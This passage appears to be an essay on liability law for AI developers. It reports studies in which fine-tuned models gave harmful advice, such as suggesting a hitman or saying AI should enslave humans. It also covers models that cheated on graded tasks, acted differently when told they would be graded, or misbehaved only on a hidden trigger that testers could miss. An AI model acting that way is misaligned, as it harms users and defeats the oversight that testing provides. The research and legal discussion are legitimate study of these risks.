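A language model consists of billions of numbers. Training adjusts them little by little until the model's answers resemble the examples it was given or receive high scores. The developer chooses the examples and the scoring method, but nobody decides the value of each number or how the model should answer each question.

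It is hard to say when a trained model has a manufacturing defect, because there may be no design document for it to depart from. A court could compare a harmful answer with the developer's published rules for the model's behavior, such as OpenAI's, but those rules describe only what the developer wants, and training may not achieve it.

Trained AI systems are also harder to test. Farnborough's engineers knew that repeated loads cause fatigue, so they tested for it by applying loads repeatedly. Someone looking for a kind of AI failure that nobody has yet described has no known mechanism to reproduce.

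### The emergent misalignment experiment

In 2025 Jan Betley, of the research group Truthful AI, and his colleagues reported a failure of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 new examples. Each example paired a programming request with an answer that contained a security flaw. The requests did not ask for insecure code.

According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the original hardly ever did. The researchers expected that, but the retrained model also gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of unrelated questions, compared with 0 per cent for the original. A user who complained about her husband got a suggestion to hire a hitman. A request for philosophical thoughts produced the answer that AI should enslave humans, according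 to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The rate of harmful answers reached 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*. Betley called the effect "emergent misalignment".

Insecure code alone did not cause the effect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that it did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the user's message. These models gave harmful answers only when the trigger was present, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

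The percentages are less reliable than they look. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that studies of the effect typically use at most about fifty questions, and sometimes fewer than ten. The rates also change with the choice of questions and the AI model that grades the answers. Using eight of Betley's questions, *Position* (2026) found misaligned answers 5.88 per cent of the time after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.52 per cent after training on scatological ones. Either the effect doesn't require malicious examples, or the test also measures something other than malice.

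The evidence that the result surprised experts is unusually good. The team found it by accident and, before publishing, asked AI safety researchers who had not seen the results what they expected. Owain Evans, a team member, says the researchers did not expect what the team had found. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes him replying to a critic who had called the outcome fairly straightforward, and notes that many people claimed afterwards to have expected it. Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight would lead us to expect such claims. The team ran the survey itself, but hindsight cannot have influenced the answers.

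### Competing explanations

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI offer a leading explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the harmful answers. On this account, the model had learned to imitate unpleasant characters from its original training text, and training on insecure code made it more likely to write like one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues traced similar patterns in other models to web documents about villains and domination.

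*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow training erodes the earlier training that aligned the model. One of Wang's results counts against the simplest version of this idea, because a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is, because it found the effect highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Domingues and colleagues observe that researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is right.

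### Blame before and after publication

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on carelessly checked code, the assistant then tells a bored user to try some expired medicine, and the user falls ill.

Before the 2025 paper, the company would have had a fairly good excuse. It could foresee that bad examples would produce bad code and that someone might exploit the flaws. But under the first Wagon Mound decision, foreseeing that harm would not make it liable for a different and unforeseeable kind. The nearest warning came in 2023, when researchers showed that fine-tuning, even on harmless examples, could make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A careful company would have repeated its safety tests after fine-tuning. Those tests might still have missed the problem, because they mostly checked how a model answered dangerous requests, whereas this user asked an innocent question.

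The excuse would be much weaker if the company had run no tests. If a fifth of answers to open-ended questions were harmful, asking ten such questions would have had about a 90 per cent chance of revealing the problem.

After publication, the company could hardly call this kind of failure unforeseeable. By June 2025 Wang and colleagues had reproduced it by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Further training on only about 200 good examples removed the misalignment in their experiment. Natural human-written data produced the effect only in limited conditions, so the risk to an ordinary developer may be small. But the test costs so little that a developer would still have to run it under the second Wagon Mound case.

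A company that tested its assistant and found nothing would be in a better position, provided it tested seriously. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some remedies hide the problem, leaving a model that passes the standard questions but misbehaves in particular contexts.

Even a developer that knows about emergent misalignment cannot predict how the effects of bad training will spread. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, to see whether faulty tasks that encourage cheating would affect its behaviour elsewhere. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded. This training affected only tasks that looked like tests, whereas training on insecure code had affected answers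 on almost any subject. Developers now know that narrow training can have wide effects, but they have to test each model to find out what those effects are.

### Which of the old lessons hold

The expert-knowledge standard from *Borel* applies well to AI developers. Much of the research is free to read online, and large developers employ many of the people who write it, so a developer that missed the 2025 paper would have less excuse than an insulation maker that missed a British factory report. But findings change quickly, which makes the standard harder to apply. In the experiments for *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples at first seemed to fix a misaligned model almost immediately, but differences in answer length turned out to explain most of this effect. Courts can expect a developer to know about such a dispute, but not to predict its outcome.

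The Aachen court's duty to act on suspicion also applies to AI developers, and they can usually meet it more easily. Checking whether a sleeping pill damages nerves takes months, whereas a developer can test its model on a worrying question thousands of times in a day. Anthropic acted early, with a study that came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack and before anyone had established what such training did to a model's wider behaviour. As with drugs, the duty is usually to investigate and warn users, not to withdraw the product after every complaint.

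Unsupported reassurance is even harder to excuse from an AI developer than it was from AECL, because no developer can test more than a small part of what its model might do. A developer can report its test results, but it cannot honestly promise that a dangerous answer is impossible. Reporting a single score can also mislead customers. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 sets of examples and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A customer would need to know, for example, whether a model might deceive users or give them dangerous advice.

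The duty to warn users works best for specific, familiar dangers. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing six judgments that ChatGPT had invented. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a long run of correct answers makes this danger worse, because a lawyer who finds the first few paragraphs accurate may stop checking. An instruction to verify every citation addresses this directly, while a notice that AI can make mistakes is closer to the vague caution on Johns-Manville's packages. But no label would do much for someone in distress who receives harmful advice, so in such cases the developer has to correct the model as well.

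Developers should also report failures they discover after release. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of misalignment and published a framework for future disclosures. That is far more than AECL told hospitals about the Therac-25, although a company that writes its own disclosure rules also decides what they cover.

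The excuse that a failure was truly new also applies to AI developers, but for less time. The makers of CFCs could use it for 44 years. Any AI developer could have used it for emergent misalignment only until the paper describing it was published.

### What is different about AI

An airliner carries passengers and a sleeping pill sedates people, so their makers can list the main conditions of use. People use the same chatbot for tax returns, chemistry homework and advice about their marriages. No test can cover all these uses. Domingues and colleagues assembled 3,202 test questions, far more than most studies of emergent misalignment. If a developer collected ten answers to each, they would still miss a fault that appeared at random in one answer out of 100,000 about 73 per cent of the time. If the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week received one answer apiece, about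 3,000 would encounter the fault. Skilled testers do better by choosing questions likely to provoke failures, but they have to guess which questions those are.

A model may also behave differently in a test than in use, as de Havilland's test cabin did. Testers may never type the trigger for a behavior, or the test may contain signs of grading that are absent in ordinary use. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for most machines, and a developer that relies on such a result should keep monitoring the model after release.

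*A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) points out that makers cannot always foresee AI risks, because some emerge only after release. That is a reasonable excuse for the first injuries, but developers are usually well placed to respond to these risks once they emerge. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can look for new problems, correct them through updates and, if necessary, withdraw the model within hours.

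Many AI failures also become visible quickly. Users noticed the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, whereas insulation workers exposed to asbestos often stayed healthy for twenty years. A developer can therefore rarely say that the evidence took decades to appear. Some harms could still emerge slowly, such as dependence on chatbots that begins in childhood, and for these asbestos and lead are the better precedents.

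Openly released models are an exception. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can copy, run or retrain it. The developer cannot recall those copies, just as DuPont could not recall CFCs from the air. Betley's team also produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, so someone who retrains an open model could cause the same fault without meaning to. The original developer can fairly blame someone who retrains a model carelessly. But it cannot count on fixing its own mistakes later, so it should test more thoroughly before release and warn people who plan to retrain the model.

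### Whether foreseeability is too weak a test

Some scholars think that autonomous systems make foreseeability a poor basis for liability. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because their makers cannot in principle predict what they will do. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents. In its example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer sold a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to treat the system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards as evidence about the people behind it.

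Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that the usual ways of controlling a human agent, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on software that makes decisions very quickly and in ways nobody can interpret. If he is right, users will often be unable to prevent the harm, which is a reason to expect more of developers.

Others see AI failures as ordinary engineering risks. Restrepo and colleagues call invented legal citations a "foreseeable engineering risk". They support this with a mathematical model in which an AI system makes several correct statements and then switches to false ones at a point that can be calculated. The model is deliberately simplified and uses values they chose, so it does not show when a real chatbot will invent a case. Their conclusion is still sound, because chatbots have invented citations many times before. It concerns lawyers more than developers,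 but if lawyers should know about this risk, developers should too.

Dickinson likewise thinks that existing law is adequate for AI. He argues that legislators who write special rules for AI have to guess how the technology will develop, and that large companies will influence the rules in their own favour. Both are real dangers, but pointing them out doesn't help a judge decide a case in which the harm really was unforeseeable.

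The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they describe the harm at different levels of detail. Matthias is right that nobody can predict each answer or action of a trained system. But as in the Edinburgh lamp case, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. An agent that gathers information from the web could obviously copy protected material, so the developer in Mukherjee and Chang's example should have considered that risk. The responsibility gap is real but much narrower than Matthias suggests. It covers kinds of failure that nobody had recognised, such as emergent misalignment before 2025.

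### Proposals for strict liability

Strict liability could close the remaining gap. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) note in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that owners can already be strictly liable for harm their animals cause, even though nobody controls everything an animal does.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts treat the training and release of the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would pay for the resulting harm even if they had been careful. He would add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked a catastrophe too large for it to pay for.

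*Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let developers escape strict liability by showing that a powerful model is safe enough. This gives them a strong reason to test and keep records. But with present methods, a developer could show only that the model had passed the tests people had thought of.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules for a defined class of AI catastrophes, modeled on those for nuclear power. Only the developer would be liable, up to a fixed limit, and victims would not have to prove fault. The limit would keep the risk insurable, but victims of the worst accidents would need another source of compensation. Ordinary accidents seem easier to insure, since *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far.

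The main theoretical objection is that strict liability still depends on foreseeability. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) argues that the law imposes strict liability on people who create a danger they can control, and that nobody can control a danger they cannot recognise. This is a good argument against making someone pay for a wholly unknown danger on the ground that they should have controlled it. It is weaker against Weil's proposal, because developers openly discuss the general dangers of advanced AI, and a person who uses explosives is liable even if they could not foresee where each fragment would land. The objection is stronger for openly released models, which the developer no longer controls.

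Strict liability also leaves the problem of proving causation, which protected the makers of leaded petrol. A family would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death. Mukherjee and Chang therefore suggest in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) that strict or no-fault schemes for particular industries could replace inquiries into causation that courts cannot resolve. Such schemes could pay people whose cases would fail in court, but they would need another way to encourage careful development, because a developer that pays the same contribution however much it tests gains nothing by testing more.
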